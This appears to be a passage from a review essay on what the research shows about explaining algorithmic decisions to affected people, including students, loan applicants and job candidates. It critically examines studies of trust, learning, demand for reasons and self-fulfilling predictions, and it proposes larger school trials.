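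| What the learner saw | Average trust, grade lower than expected | Average trust, grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and general procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure, raw grades and adjustments | 2.77 | 3.89 |

The general account restored trust among disappointed learners, but those who saw their classmates' raw grades trusted the system slightly less than those who saw no explanation. Kizilcec concluded that the amount of information made no difference to learners whose grade met their expectations. But their average trust was about half a point lower with the general account, so the two columns meet in the middle row partly because satisfied learners trusted the system less there.

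The 103 learners fell into six groups of about 17 on average, and with groups that small, a difference between two averages has a standard error of roughly 0.4. The 0.70 rise that came with the general account is less than two standard errors, so it could be chance. The 0.95 drop between the second and third rows is harder to attribute to chance. Kizilcec tested the overall pattern, which would appear in about 3.5% of such experiments if information had the same effect on both kinds of learner.

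Kizilcec offers two reasons why the extra data might have backfired. It may have confused people, since learners who saw it rated their understanding lower than those who read only the general account. It may also have drawn their attention away from the fairness of the method and back to the disappointing result. Some learners may also have been right to trust the grade less. Someone who sees that two classmates gave her 9 and a third gave her 4 finds out that her grade depends on one person's opinion. A trust score would not distinguish her from a learner who was confused.

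It also cannot show whether the system deserved the trust that the general account restored, because a company with a poor algorithm could write an equally reassuring account. The general account described the adjustment as a way of removing bias, and Kizilcec suspects that this reassurance may have been necessary for the effect.

The result is awkward for researchers on open learner models, who want students to see the evidence behind the assessment. Going by Kizilcec's figures, the girl at 37% might be happier with a sentence about how the software allows for slips and lucky guesses than with a list of her answers and how each one changed her score. But unlike the online learners, whose grades were final, she can raise her score by answering more problems. This difference may matter, because she can use the information in the list.

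### Asking about a hint

Kizilcec decided what each learner saw, so the experiment shows how people react to information, not how often they seek it. *Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2019) reports a pilot in which nine university students could ask for the reasoning. They used an interactive simulation that teaches an algorithm for constraint satisfaction problems, such as drawing up a timetable without clashes. The software tracked how each student used its tools. When a student's habits resembled those of earlier students who had learned little, it gave a hint, such as pressing the reset button less often.

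For the pilot, the researchers added a button labelled "explain hint". It opened a panel where students could say what they would have liked to know, but it gave no explanation. The students opened the panel for 51% of the hints they received. In 21 of their 44 responses, they asked why the system had given the hint, and in 14 they asked how the system had chosen it. In six they wanted no explanation, and in three they asked for something else.

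People mainly ask "why" or "how", and the two questions need different answers. Someone who asks "why" wants the assessment and its link to the outcome, such as "You have been resetting a lot, and students who do that tend to learn less." Someone who asks "how" wants the calculation, including the weight of each rule and the ranking of possible hints. The girl with the fractions would be asking "why" if she wanted to know what the extra problem was for, and "how" if she wanted to know where the 37% came from. The students in the pilot asked "why" one and a half times as often as "how".

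The 51% figure probably overstates how often students would ask on their own. The researchers had told the nine students that they wanted feedback on explanations and had shown them how to use the button, and people who have agreed to give feedback tend to give it. Even then, the students did not ask about almost half of the hints. Some said they had asked out of curiosity, so disappointment is not the only motive.

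Earlier research that Conati, Barral and colleagues review suggests that people can like explanations without looking for them. In one study, 86% of the users of a film recommender liked having explanations. In a survey about everyday, low-stakes software, such as search suggestions and automatic playlists, most people already had a reasonable idea of how it worked, and only a few wanted to know more.

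### After a refusal

Bad news also seems to change the kind of explanation people want. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) used a market research method for comparing products. They repeatedly showed people two explanations of the same decision and asked which one a fictional customer would prefer. One was always a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have changed the result, and the other ranked the factors that had counted most.

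Their second study had 960 participants and covered four situations. The customer had applied for either a small loan to buy a laptop or a mortgage, and the lender had either approved or refused it. Participants clearly preferred the ranked factors to the counterfactual explanation after an approval, but showed no significant preference between the formats after a refusal. Ramon and colleagues had predicted a shift of this kind, because a counterfactual explanation describes how the customer could have lost the loan if it was approved, and how she could have got it if it was refused.

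Refusals mattered more in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025), which reports answers that 698 Americans gave in 2022. Each person read one of six scenarios and ranked six styles of explanation. Overall, people preferred the complete version, which listed every factor. But those who read about a refused loan preferred to hear what would have earned the loan, or how the applicant differed from someone who had got one.

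In two other scenarios with bad news, people also valued a comparison about as highly as the complete list. One compared a late arrival predicted by a driving app with the usual journey, and the other compared someone at high risk of heart trouble with a person who was not at risk. It makes sense that someone with an unwelcome result wants to know why she didn't get a better one. But Ahn and Alikhani had no scenario in which the loan was approved, so their study cannot show that the refusal, rather than something else about loans, caused the preference for comparisons.

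Both surveys seem to contradict Kizilcec, because their participants wanted more information. Ramon and colleagues found that people mostly preferred explanations with six factors to those with three. One possible reason is that the survey participants had lost nothing, since they were choosing for an invented customer or imagining a decision, while Kizilcec's learners had just received a real grade. The extra information was also of a different kind. More factors give a person more reasons for the result, whereas a learner can use a raw grade from a classmate as evidence to question whether the result was right. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

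Some of Ahn and Alikhani's participants also wanted confirmation of what they already believed. In written comments, 135 of them justified their ranking by pointing to a factor they thought important or irrelevant. Several people in the loan scenario chose an explanation because it mentioned income, which they were sure was decisive. They would be satisfied with an explanation that named income even if the model had ignored income.

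In both studies, participants had to choose among explanations and could not answer that the customer wouldn't bother to read one. The results therefore rank the kinds of explanation but don't show how much people want any of them.

### Grounds for an appeal

When asked to discuss explanations, people often say they want one so that they can do something with it. For *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or the polling company Ipsos, held five workshops in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States at the end of 2019. The 60 participants discussed imaginary systems for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and helping the police.

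Several participants linked explanations to appeals. "You need the explanation to make the appeal," said one American. Another said an explanation might show a person that she has no reason to appeal, so a school that explained its decisions could get fewer complaints. Others wanted explanations to learn how to raise a credit score or prepare for the next job application.

The same participants readily gave up their demand for an explanation when they had no use for one. Some saw no need to explain a fine for running a red light. One American participant, who didn't expect to understand the explanation anyway, chose the most accurate system, provided it was still possible to appeal and discuss the result with someone. This is close to Karlan and Kugelberg's point that a pupil can get a re-mark without learning the examiner's reasons.

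Woodruff and colleagues report that the severity of the consequences sometimes mattered to participants but was often not their main consideration. Participants also cared about whether the decision was mechanical or a matter of judgement, whether they could act on the information, and whether they would get another chance. A rejected job applicant can apply elsewhere, but one German participant pointed out that if every employer used the same system, a thousand applications would all get the same answer. A student would face a similar problem if every school in her area used the same software to sort pupils into maths groups.

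Some participants wanted the chance to ask for an exception even when a decision was correct under the rules. Woodruff and colleagues call this "negotiability", and no explanation could provide it. Participants described phoning a credit card company about sudden medical bills and finding a sympathetic person who would bend the rules. Similarly, a student who did badly in the week of a funeral may understand why the software lowered her estimate and still want somebody to disregard that week.

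The workshops lasted three hours and dealt with imaginary decisions, and the moderators had introduced explanation and appeal as features to choose between. The participants' reasons are plausible, but their comments cannot show how many people would make the effort to ask for the reasoning in real life.

### Why anyone wants the system

An affected person may also have questions about the institution that an explanation of the model would not answer. In *Information That Matters* (2024), Schmude, Koesten and colleagues interviewed 24 people, mostly job-seekers, employment counsellors, care workers and retired people. Half considered a system that Austria's public employment service had planned to use to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work, and the other half considered a wristband that raises an alarm when an elderly wearer falls. Each person had half an hour to ask a researcher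 anything about the system before voting on whether to adopt it.

People who saw high risks mostly asked what the institution intended, while people who saw low risks asked how the system operated. Most of the 18 questions about why a system was being introduced concerned the employment model, as did 13 of the 14 questions about how a system would affect relations between people. Of the 31 questions about practical use, such as charging and waterproofing, 30 concerned the wristband. Eleven of the 12 people who considered the wristband voted for it, compared with five of the 12 who considered the employment model.

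This doesn't show that perceived risk produced the questions. Most people who considered the wristband saw little risk in it, while opinions of the employment model varied widely. But people have reason to ask about showering with a device they wear, whatever they think of its risks. To separate the effect of perceived risk from that of the type of system, Schmude and colleagues would have had to compare people who judged the same system differently, and 12 people for each system are too few for that.

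The employment model was a logistic regression, a fairly simple formula that combines weighted facts such as a person's age and education, so it was about as interpretable as models of people get. Job-seekers and counsellors did ask about the formula, and 28 of the 31 questions about which facts a system used concerned this model. But they could not have learned from the exact weights whether the employment service wanted to help job-seekers or to save money on them. A pupil in the lower maths group may have similar doubts about her school's motives.

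Participants asked most often about technical matters such as accuracy, limits and output, which accounted for 187 of their 388 questions. Many of the technical questions came only in the second 15 minutes, after the researcher gave participants a list of questions that AI developers and designers had helped produce. People may want to know how often a system makes mistakes but not think to ask. A few participants said they would probably not care about the system even if an institution used it on them, in some cases because they thought their opinion would make no difference. Someone who doesn't ask for reasons may therefore be content, or may think that asking won't change anything.

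### What teachers and doctors ask for

Professional users have a different reason to ask, because they have to decide whether to follow the advice. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers. The doctors imagined using an AI system to help choose a drug dose, and the teachers imagined using one to place students in courses of different levels. All of them described what they would want to know and what they would do with that information.

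Doctors and teachers wanted to know which facts about the patient or student had led to the recommendation, and what would have changed it. But they most often mentioned information from outside the model. Doctors wanted research papers and clinical guidelines beside the recommendation, and teachers wanted state standards and averages, so that they could check it against sources they already trusted. They also asked who had built the system, what colleagues had done with similar recommendations, and how quickly someone would correct a mistake. One teacher said that waiting a semester for a correction would destroy their faith in the system, because the placement decision has to be made now.

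Much of this would help a teacher whether the model was opaque or interpretable. A teacher who can see a student's scores next to the state average can question a placement without knowing how the software chose it. But she would be judging the placement by her own reasoning, and could miss a mistake in the software's reasoning if the recommended course still seemed plausible.

Mansi and colleagues also counted what participants said they would do with the information. Participants most often described mental steps, such as comparing a recommendation with what they knew or setting expectations. They mentioned talking to someone, contacting support or changing something in the system far less often. A log of clicks would miss most of the uses they described. The interviews involved only five teachers and a mock screen whose buttons suggested some of the answers, so they are better evidence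 of the range of questions than of how common each one is.

### When an explanation costs accuracy

When surveys ask people whether explanations are important, they tend to say yes. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, described 20 uses of AI to samples representative of the American and British populations by age, race and gender. They asked how important it was, on a scale from 1 to 5, that people could understand the AI in each use. The average was 3.70 in the United States and 3.68 in Britain. In both countries, people rated high-stakes uses about 1.5 points above low-stakes ones. They also gave higher ratings to systems that allocate something scarce, such as jobs or medical care.

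High stakes and scarcity usually go together, so the researchers varied them independently in an experiment. They showed 84 people several versions of the same application, such as an AI allocating vaccines. Higher stakes and greater scarcity each led people to consider an explanation more important. This is the clearest evidence that stakes matter, but it concerns what people say about a system in the abstract. Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, cite an experiment in which 267 people judged a fictional loan decision. Whether the loan was for a home or a holiday had no detectable effect on how fair they found the information or the procedure.

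Asking people how important an explanation is also doesn't show what they would give up to get one. Nussberger and colleagues made participants choose between an AI that was easier to understand and one that was more accurate. Participants tended to choose the more accurate one, especially when the stakes were high and the resource was scarce, which were the same conditions that had made them value explanations.

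*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries that faced the same choice with much more time to think. In February 2019, 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing four uses of AI. For each use, the jurors chose among three systems. The first explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert, the second gave partial explanations and was as accurate as the expert, and the third gave no explanations but was more accurate than the expert.

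| Use | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Screening job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors' reasons suggest they cared about what a person could do with the explanation. The stakes don't explain this pattern, because a wrong decision could ruin a life in at least three of the four cases. A patient with a stroke needs the right treatment quickly, and one juror recalled hearing in evidence that most stroke patients don't ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. Another compared a kidney match to a lottery, where the winner doesn't care about the order of the balls. In recruitment and criminal justice, jurors thought explanations would help people improve their prospects and help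 others spot bias. Participants in Woodruff and colleagues' workshops made much the same distinction.

The jurors' votes on criminal justice don't fit Nussberger and colleagues' finding that high stakes lead people to favour accuracy. The survey participants answered quickly and the jurors deliberated for days, but 36 jurors are too few to say that deliberation explains the difference. Even the two juries disagreed on recruitment. Fourteen of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose the middle system, while the votes in Manchester split evenly among all three.

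Neither jury considered schools. Placement in a maths group is more like the recruitment case than the stroke case, because the pupil can work on her weak points and apply to move up. Most jurors would therefore probably have given up some accuracy to get her at least a partial explanation. That trade-off may not be necessary, because the organisers set the accuracy of the three systems to make the choice clear, not to match real products. If an interpretable model predicts a pupil's results as well as an opaque one, the votes for the most accurate system are no reason for a school to prefer the opaque one.

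### Measuring the demand outside experiments

An unpleasant surprise has the most direct support among the conditions that seem to make people ask for reasons, because Kizilcec's learners had received real grades. But that experiment could not separate surprise from loss, because too few learners had underrated themselves for Kizilcec to examine pleasant surprises. A student whose grade is far better than she expected might want an explanation just as much. High stakes raise the demand for reasons in surveys, but less consistently in workshops and juries, where people seemed to care more about whether they could act on the answer. The evidence that a possible appeal increases demand comes only from what people said in discussion. None of these studies randomly assigned the right to appeal and counted requests for reasons.

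A study of a real system could do this. Suppose a group of schools uses early-warning software like the system Kieser and colleagues imagined, and every notice to a student includes a small "Why?" link. Before the notice arrives, each student predicts whether the software will flag her, so the researchers can tell surprising flags from expected ones. The schools then tell a random half of the students that a teacher will review the flag if they object. The researchers would count how many students in each group follow the link, how many of those read to the end, and how many go on to object.

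Such a study would need far more people than the experiments so far. If 5% of students followed the link when no review was available and 10% when one was, the researchers would need about 435 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study should also run for at least a year, because students may click on a new link out of curiosity and ignore it by the spring. To measure how much students value the explanation, the researchers could require some of them to write a short request instead of clicking, and count how many do.

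A low count would be hard to interpret on its own. Students cannot ask about a model if they do not know that one flagged them, so every notice would have to say plainly that software produced the flag. Some students would not ask because they expect nobody to listen, like the people in Schmude and colleagues' interviews who thought their opinion made no difference. So the researchers would have to interview a random sample of the students who never clicked.

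The researchers would also have to recruit beyond the volunteers who usually answer questions about AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) lists people with low digital skills, people on lower incomes, and Black and Asian people as groups that surveys tend to miss. Some people in these groups may have the most reason to question a flag. If students from these groups rarely click the link, the researchers should check whether it was easy to find and the explanation easy to read before concluding that the students did not want an explanation.

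## What changes when people are shown the reasoning

Even if few students click a "Why?" link, a school could show all of them the reasons. Whether that would help depends on what people learn, believe and do after seeing them. Researchers have measured all three, often with conflicting results.

### A bar and a question

At a minimum, a designer can show people the model's assessment of them. TARDIS, the job-interview trainer, showed young people charts of how a machine-learned model had rated their voice, gaze and gestures. Conati and colleagues describe a controlled study from 2018 with 28 people aged 16 to 18, half of whom saw the charts. Those who saw them improved significantly in key interview behaviours. But a study with 14 people in each group is likely to detect an effect only if it is very large, enough to put the average person with charts ahead of about 85% of those without.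 Small studies that do find an effect also tend to overestimate it, and Conati, Barral and colleagues later called this one preliminary.

A larger study with the same design would still not show why users improved. Advisers used the charts to talk through the interviews, so a user may have improved because she saw that her voice was flat, because the charts made her think back over what she had said, or because her adviser gave better advice.

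The same doubt applies to an equation-solving tutor that Long and Aleven described in 2017. It estimates a pupil's mastery of each skill by Bayesian knowledge tracing and shows each estimate as a bar. As Conati and colleagues explain, the tutor asks the pupil to rate her own knowledge of each skill before she sees the bars. The bars then grow or shrink to reflect the problem she has just finished, and she can compare them with her own rating. Long and Aleven tested this in two classroom experiments with 302 seventh- and eighth-grade pupils. In the smaller experiment, pupils who saw the bars did better on an equation-solving test. In the larger one, the bars helped only pupils who also had a say in choosing their next problem.

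Long and Aleven compared pupils who had both the bars and the self-rating with pupils who had neither. Suppose the fractions student rates her grasp of the topic at 80% and then sees 37% on the bar. The surprise may send her back to her notes. But being asked to rate herself might be enough to do that, and a teacher can ask on paper. A short quiz would also let her check her guess without a model. To separate the effects of the question and the bars, researchers would need to compare pupils who get only the question, only the bars, both, or neither. In 2020, *Supporting knowledge monitoring ability*, which covers university courses in Java and databases, still found too little evidence in earlier work that such displays improve students' awareness of what they know.

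### How a tutor arrives at a hint

A skill bar does not show the model's reasoning. The nine pilot users of the constraint-satisfaction tutor mostly wanted to know why they got a hint, and the tutor later gained pages that show much of its reasoning.

The tutor teaches an algorithm for problems such as drawing up a timetable. If maths must come before art and the day has three periods, maths cannot be in the third period and art cannot be in the first. The algorithm removes impossible values in this way, one constraint at a time. Students explore it on a diagram, where they can click on a single constraint, let the software work through all of them, split the problem into cases, go back a step or start again.

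No teacher had written down what good exploration looks like, so Conati, Barral and colleagues used records of 110 earlier students who had used the simulation without hints. They measured each student's habits, such as how often she reset the problem and how long she paused after a click, and used tests before and after to measure how much she had learned. A clustering algorithm, which groups similar cases, split the students into those who had learned more and those who had learned less. Another algorithm extracted rules describing each group's habits, four for the higher-learning group and 15 for the lower. One rule for the lower group is frequent resetting, and one for the higher group is pausing to think after clicking on a constraint. A rule gets more weight if the habit is common in its own group and rare in the other.

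After each action by a new student, the software calculates a score for each group:

score = total weight of the group's rules that she matches / total weight of all the group's rules

In an example on one of the explanation pages, a student matches lower-learning rules with a combined weight of 432 out of 1,383, which the page gives as 0.313 (it is closer to 0.312). She matches none of the higher-learning rules, so her score there is 0 out of 376. Because her lower-learning score is higher, the software classifies her as a lower learner.

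Only the comparison between the scores matters. The 0.313 is not a probability, though she could easily read it as a 31% chance of doing badly. If she had also matched two of the four higher-learning rules, and those two had average weight, her higher-learning score would have been 0.5 and the software would have classified her as a higher learner.

The software then adds up the weights of the matched rules that point to each possible hint. In the example, resetting less often scores 98, relying less on the automatic mode scores 87, and pausing longer after small steps scores 18, so the student gets the hint about resetting. If she does not change her habits within 40 actions, the software repeats the advice more forcefully, for instance by highlighting part of the screen.

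A button on the hint opens a six-page explanation. Three tabs cover why she got the hint, why the software predicts that she will learn less, and why it uses these rules. Further pages show how it calculated her scores, chose the hint and ranked the alternatives. The designers wanted the explanation to be accurate and complete without overwhelming anyone. Where those aims conflicted, they gave up completeness, so the pages do not explain how the clustering worked or how it produced the rules.

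The pages also cannot show that resetting causes poor learning, because weak students may reset when they are lost. The best evidence for the advice is a 2015 experiment in which 19 students who got the hints learned the algorithm better than 19 who did not. That experiment tested the hints as a set, so it gives little evidence to a student who disputes the one about resetting.

### More trust, the same learning

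For a controlled study of the explanations, published in 2021, Conati, Barral and colleagues recruited 72 people at their university who knew some computer science. Each spent up to three hours reading a textbook chapter, taking a test, solving three problems in the tutor and taking another test. The software gave no hints to 25 people it classified as learning well, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. That left 30 students who could open explanations and 17 who got hints without explanations. The researchers also excluded the six students who never opened an explanation, and compared the other 24 with the 17.

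The 24 students opened an explanation for three-quarters of their hints and looked at it for an average of 38.5 seconds per hint, although one student spent less than a second and another more than two minutes. Most kept to the "why" tabs, and nobody opened the page on how the software ranked the hints.

They gave significantly higher ratings than the 17 for trusting the tutor to give appropriate hints, finding the hints helpful and wanting them again. Their ratings of how well they understood why they got the hints were not significantly higher. The two groups learned about the same amount. The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that a student achieved, so a student who goes from 40 to 70 out of 100 gains 30 of a possible 60 points and scores 0.5. The average was 0.49 with explanations and 0.45 without.

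Leaving out the six weakens the finding about trust. Asked why they had not opened an explanation, some said the hint was clear enough, but others said they did not want hints or did not find them useful. The 17 students in the comparison group presumably included some who felt the same way, and their low ratings stayed in that group's average. Suppose explanations have no effect, and four in five students rate the hints 4 out of 5 for helpfulness while the fifth rates them 2 and would never open an explanation. The comparison group would average 3.6, and the students who opened explanations would average 4.0. All 30 students had rated the hints, so the researchers could have avoided the problem by comparing all 30 with the 17.

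The finding about learning is weak for a different reason. With groups of 24 and 17 students, a study can reliably detect only differences of nearly 0.9 standard deviations or more, and few changes to teaching have an effect that large. The explanations may have had a modest benefit that the study was too small to detect.

The researchers also found that less conscientious students tended to learn more with explanations, while more conscientious students tended to learn less. But they tested 11 traits and abilities for such effects. Even if none of the 11 made any difference, there would be about a 43% chance that at least one would look significant.

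### Explanations that open by themselves

*Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (Bahel, Sriram and Conati, 2024) built on that finding with 39 students who scored low on both conscientiousness and "need for cognition", a liking for effortful thinking. For 23 of them, the first page of the explanation opened automatically beside each hint. If a student tried to close the pages within 27 seconds, a box appeared with reasons to read them and asked her to confirm. The other 16 had the original version, with the button. Three of the 23 never got a hint, leaving 20 in that group.

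| | Explanation opens by itself (20 students) | Explanation behind a button (16 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Students who read past the first page | 14 | 3 |
| Average time looking at explanations, per hint | 34 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Average learning gain | 0.7 | 0.2 |

If gains were normally distributed, about 93% of the students in the first column would have gained more than 0.4, against about 2% of those in the second. It would be surprising if half a minute of reading per hint had an effect that large. The effect looks so large partly because gains varied very little within each group, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.1, while the figures from the 2021 study imply roughly 0.3. The researchers had also removed one outlier from each group, which narrows the spread.

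Both groups could read explanations, so the experiment compares two ways of delivering them. It comes close to comparing explanations with no explanations, because nine of the 16 students with the button never pressed it. But the new version also changed the size and colour of the hint's text to make it stand out, because students in a pilot had looked at the explanation before the hint and become confused. Students may have learned more because they noticed the hints, whether or not they cared about the explanations.

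Across all the students, those who spent longer on the explanations tended to learn more. This pattern would appear whatever the cause, because one group both spent longer and learned more. Two students with the original version read the later pages for 171 and 227 seconds per hint, far longer than anyone else in their group, and both learned very little.

Students who got the explanations automatically reported a better general understanding of why they received hints, but not significantly more trust. They tended to find the pages more distracting and confusing than did students who opened them by choice. The 2021 study found the opposite: more trust, but no detectable gain in understanding or learning. If both results hold up, a school that judged explanations by how much students liked them could pick the version that teaches less.

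A shorter message may be enough. In a 2023 experiment by Hostetter and colleagues, summarised by Bahel and colleagues, a probability tutor advised students to solve an exercise alone, solve it with the software or let the software solve it. The tutor added a simple explanation of why following the advice would be useful, with one version for students who wanted to learn and another for students who wanted to finish quickly. These tailored messages improved learning. They explained why the advice was useful but not how the model had arrived at it. A designer could write such messages for an opaque model too, so this result gives little support to the argument that tutors need interpretable models.

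### When people see the mistakes

Explanations can also lower people's opinion of a system. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, asked people to write about an emotional experience while a dial showed how positive or negative the software rated the text. The software, crude by present standards, gave fixed weights to 600 words and added up the weights of those it found. Some participants saw only the dial, while others also saw each word that affected the rating light up in green, orange or red.

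The main experiment had 41 participants. Each rated the mood of her own text and the mood that the software had found in it, and the gap between the two ratings showed how far the software had departed from what she expected. Springer and Whittaker then fitted a formula for how accurate people thought the software was:

- dial only: perceived accuracy = 6.99 − 1.74 × gap
- dial and coloured words: perceived accuracy = 5.59 − 0.68 × gap

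When the software agreed with the writer, the coloured words lowered its rating from about 7.0 to 5.6. When it was off by three points, they raised its rating from about 1.8 to 3.5. The effect reversed at a gap of about 1.3 points. In Kizilcec's study, satisfied learners similarly trusted their grades somewhat less after reading how the software adjusted them.

The participants' comments suggest why. One had written "I was not thrilled" and saw the software count "thrilled" as a happy word. People who had assumed the software understood their text found it was only adding up words. Others, who had thought the dial was moving at random, could at least see that it followed a method.

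The software accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in people's moods, so a user who rated it lower after seeing how it handled "not thrilled" had learned something true about it. Springer and Whittaker describe this loss of confidence as a harm, which it would be for a company selling the software. The people reassured by the coloured words had more reason to doubt the software, because it had just misread their own feelings. Showing the reasoning therefore made trust more accurate for some people and less accurate for others.

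Similarly, the girl with the fractions may think that 37% is about right until she sees that the software counted a typing slip as evidence against her. She would then rightly trust the figure less.

### Scores that come true

People who learn what a model predicts about them may start to behave that way. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Bauer and Gill, 2023) tested this with 566 people who played the borrower in an investment game for small sums of real money. In the game, an investor can keep ten units or hand them to the borrower. If she hands them over, they triple to 30, and the borrower returns as many as he likes, including none.

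A machine learning model used borrowers' questionnaire answers to predict whether each of them would return more than ten units, the point at which the investor comes out ahead. Some borrowers learned that the investor had seen this prediction before deciding, others learned that the investor had not seen it, and a comparison group heard nothing about predictions. Borrowers in the first two groups stated what they would repay under each prediction before they knew their own, so Bauer and Gill could see how the same person reacted to both.

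| What the borrower learned | Average repayment if the model predicted more than 10 | Average repayment if the model predicted 10 or less |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction, which the investor had seen | 13.45 | 9.13 |
| The prediction, which the investor had not seen | 13.22 | 10.45 |

The comparison group repaid 12.15 on average, so people moved towards the prediction in both directions. Nearly all of the movement came from wrong predictions, and correct ones made no significant difference. Borrowers whose other answers suggested they usually return favours repaid 13.73 when they heard no prediction, and 9.49 when they learned the investor had seen a prediction of 10 or less. Borrowers who seemed less inclined to return favours repaid 9.41 when they heard no prediction, and 12.46 when the prediction was generous.

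Bauer and Gill think people took the prediction as a sign of what others expected of them. The source of the prediction also mattered. When borrowers learned that human experts had made the low prediction and that the investor had invested anyway, they repaid 12.03, almost the same as the comparison group. They may have seen the investor's decision to ignore the experts as real trust, which they did not want to disappoint.

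The constraint-satisfaction tutor has a tab headed "Why am I predicted to be lower learning?", and a student who reads that might try less hard. Bauer and Gill's game is a poor guide to the size of this effect, because a borrower can repay any sum he likes, while a student can choose how much to practise but not whether she understands fractions. Bauer and Gill also told people how the model worked in general, but not which of their answers had led to the prediction. Knowing which answers mattered might have kept some of them from being swayed by the prediction. A student who can see that her low score comes from homework she missed while in hospital has grounds to ignore it, which she would not have if she saw only the score.

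The result is a problem for anyone who would rather rely on testing than on explanations. The model's predictions were 19% more accurate when borrowers knew about them than in the comparison group, because some borrowers changed their behaviour to match. If a school tells students that its early-warning software has flagged them, and a student with a wrong flag gives up and fails, the flag will look correct in the school's records. To detect this, the school would have to choose some flagged students at random not to tell, then compare their outcomes with those of the students it told. As a partial remedy, Bauer and Gill suggest letting people check and correct their data before the model scores them.

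### Applicants in front of a camera

Disclosure can also improve behaviour. *From Opacity to Transparency*, a set of experiments by Lakhiwal, Liu and colleagues published since 2025, studied job interviews in which applicants record their answers on video with no interviewer present. In the first main experiment, 466 people answered questions for an invented management job. Some expected a person to evaluate the recording, and others expected AI to do it. A third group also expected AI, but was told what it would assess, how and why.

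People who expected an AI evaluator and got no explanation of it were more stressed than people who expected a human evaluator, and admitted to inventing more stories about themselves. With an explanation, both stress and invention were back to about the level of the group with a human evaluator. Lakhiwal and colleagues found the same pattern among 398 people applying for a real two-hour writing job that paid $50. Unexplained AI raised the invention score by 0.42 on a seven-point scale, and the explanation lowered it by 0.33. Unexplained AI also raised stress by 0.87, and the explanation lowered it by 0.71. The applicants admitted to very little invention, an average of 1.5 on the seven-point scale, and some may have invented more than they admitted. But outside evaluators who compared each interview with a sample of the applicant's writing also saw the most exaggeration in the group with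 unexplained AI.

In this study, people made more things up when they did not know how the system worked, which is some evidence against the worry that people who do know will game it. However, the explanation was general, and a list of exactly which expressions earn points might tempt applicants to practise them. Applicants who expected a human evaluator behaved much the same whether or not they got a similar explanation, perhaps because people already have a fair idea of how others judge them.

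Explaining the process to applicants did not correct the scores. The interview software rated people's faces for qualities such as trustworthiness and cooperation. In the first experiment, the people who had made up the most received the highest average score, 61 out of 100, compared with 57 for the other two groups. When evaluators could see such scores, they relied on them and gave less weight to their own judgement.

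Telling people that AI is involved without telling them what it looks for may be the worst of these options. PsyPost (2026) reported on research in which job applicants masked their emotions and acted more analytically when they believed AI was evaluating them. Some rules, including one in New York City, require employers to tell applicants when they use automated tools. An employer who does only that could make applicants more guarded without helping them show what they can do.

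### Trust that a system has earned

Several of these studies measured trust by asking people how much they trusted a system. Trust is justified if people rely on the system when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong, and a higher average rating cannot show whether they do.

Suppose a tutor gives students 100 hints, of which 84 suit them and 16 do not. Without explanations, students follow 70% of both the suitable and the unsuitable hints. Reassuring explanations raise both rates to 80%. Informative explanations also raise the rate for suitable hints to 80%, but lower it to 30% for unsuitable ones, because students can see what went wrong.

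| | Good hints followed | Bad hints followed | All hints followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 59 | 11 | 70 |
| Reassuring explanation | 67 | 13 | 80 |
| Informative explanation | 67 | 5 | 72 |

The reassuring explanation scores higher than the informative one if researchers count how many hints students follow, and it would probably score higher on a questionnaire about trust too, but the informative one serves students better. The results of the 2021 study of the constraint-satisfaction tutor do not show which kind its students had. The software classified students correctly about 84% of the time, so some of the 41 students in the comparison may have got hints they did not need. The explanations ought to have lowered those students' trust, but the researchers reported only averages, and with so few students they could hardly have done more.

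Britland's 2010 experiment came closer to measuring justified trust, because it recorded which planted errors students corrected. But every student could see and edit the model, so the experiment cannot show whether seeing the reasoning made them better at finding errors.

### A trial that would answer the question

Schools could test explanations properly with the fractions tutor. The researchers would randomly assign students to one of four versions:

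- the next problem, with nothing else;
- the next problem and the skill bar;
- the bar and the reasons for it, in the plain words a teacher might use to explain why one mistake counted for so much;
- the bar and a friendly message of the same length that contains nothing about the student's answers.

The friendly message is a control, because any extra text may hold a student's attention or reassure her. If it raises trust as much as the real reasons do, the trust ratings in earlier studies are weak evidence about whether reasons matter. In each version, half of the students would also rate their own knowledge before every section. This would separate the effect of the bar from that of the self-rating, which Long and Aleven tested together.

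The main measure should be a test that teachers set about a month after students finish the section. Teachers would also give short paper quizzes during the term, so that the researchers could find students whose estimates were badly wrong. The researchers could then count how many of those students disputed their estimate, and how many other students disputed a correct one. They would not need to plant errors in children's records, which Bauer and Gill's results suggest could do harm. The quizzes would also show whether students who saw a wrongly low bar practised less than students with an equally wrong estimate that they never saw.

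The researchers would have to analyse all students in their assigned groups, including those who never read any of the explanation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of 0.2 standard deviations, they would need about 400 students for each of the four versions, or 1,600 in all, and more if they assigned whole classes. The largest student experiment with the constraint-satisfaction tutor included 41 students in its analysis.

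If students who saw the reasons did better on the later test than students who saw the friendly message, and found more of the wrong estimates, that would provide the evidence now missing from the teaching argument for interpretable models. If students who saw only the bar did as well as those who saw the reasons, a school could show the assessment without the reasoning. If students who only rated themselves also did as well, the school might not need to show them the model.

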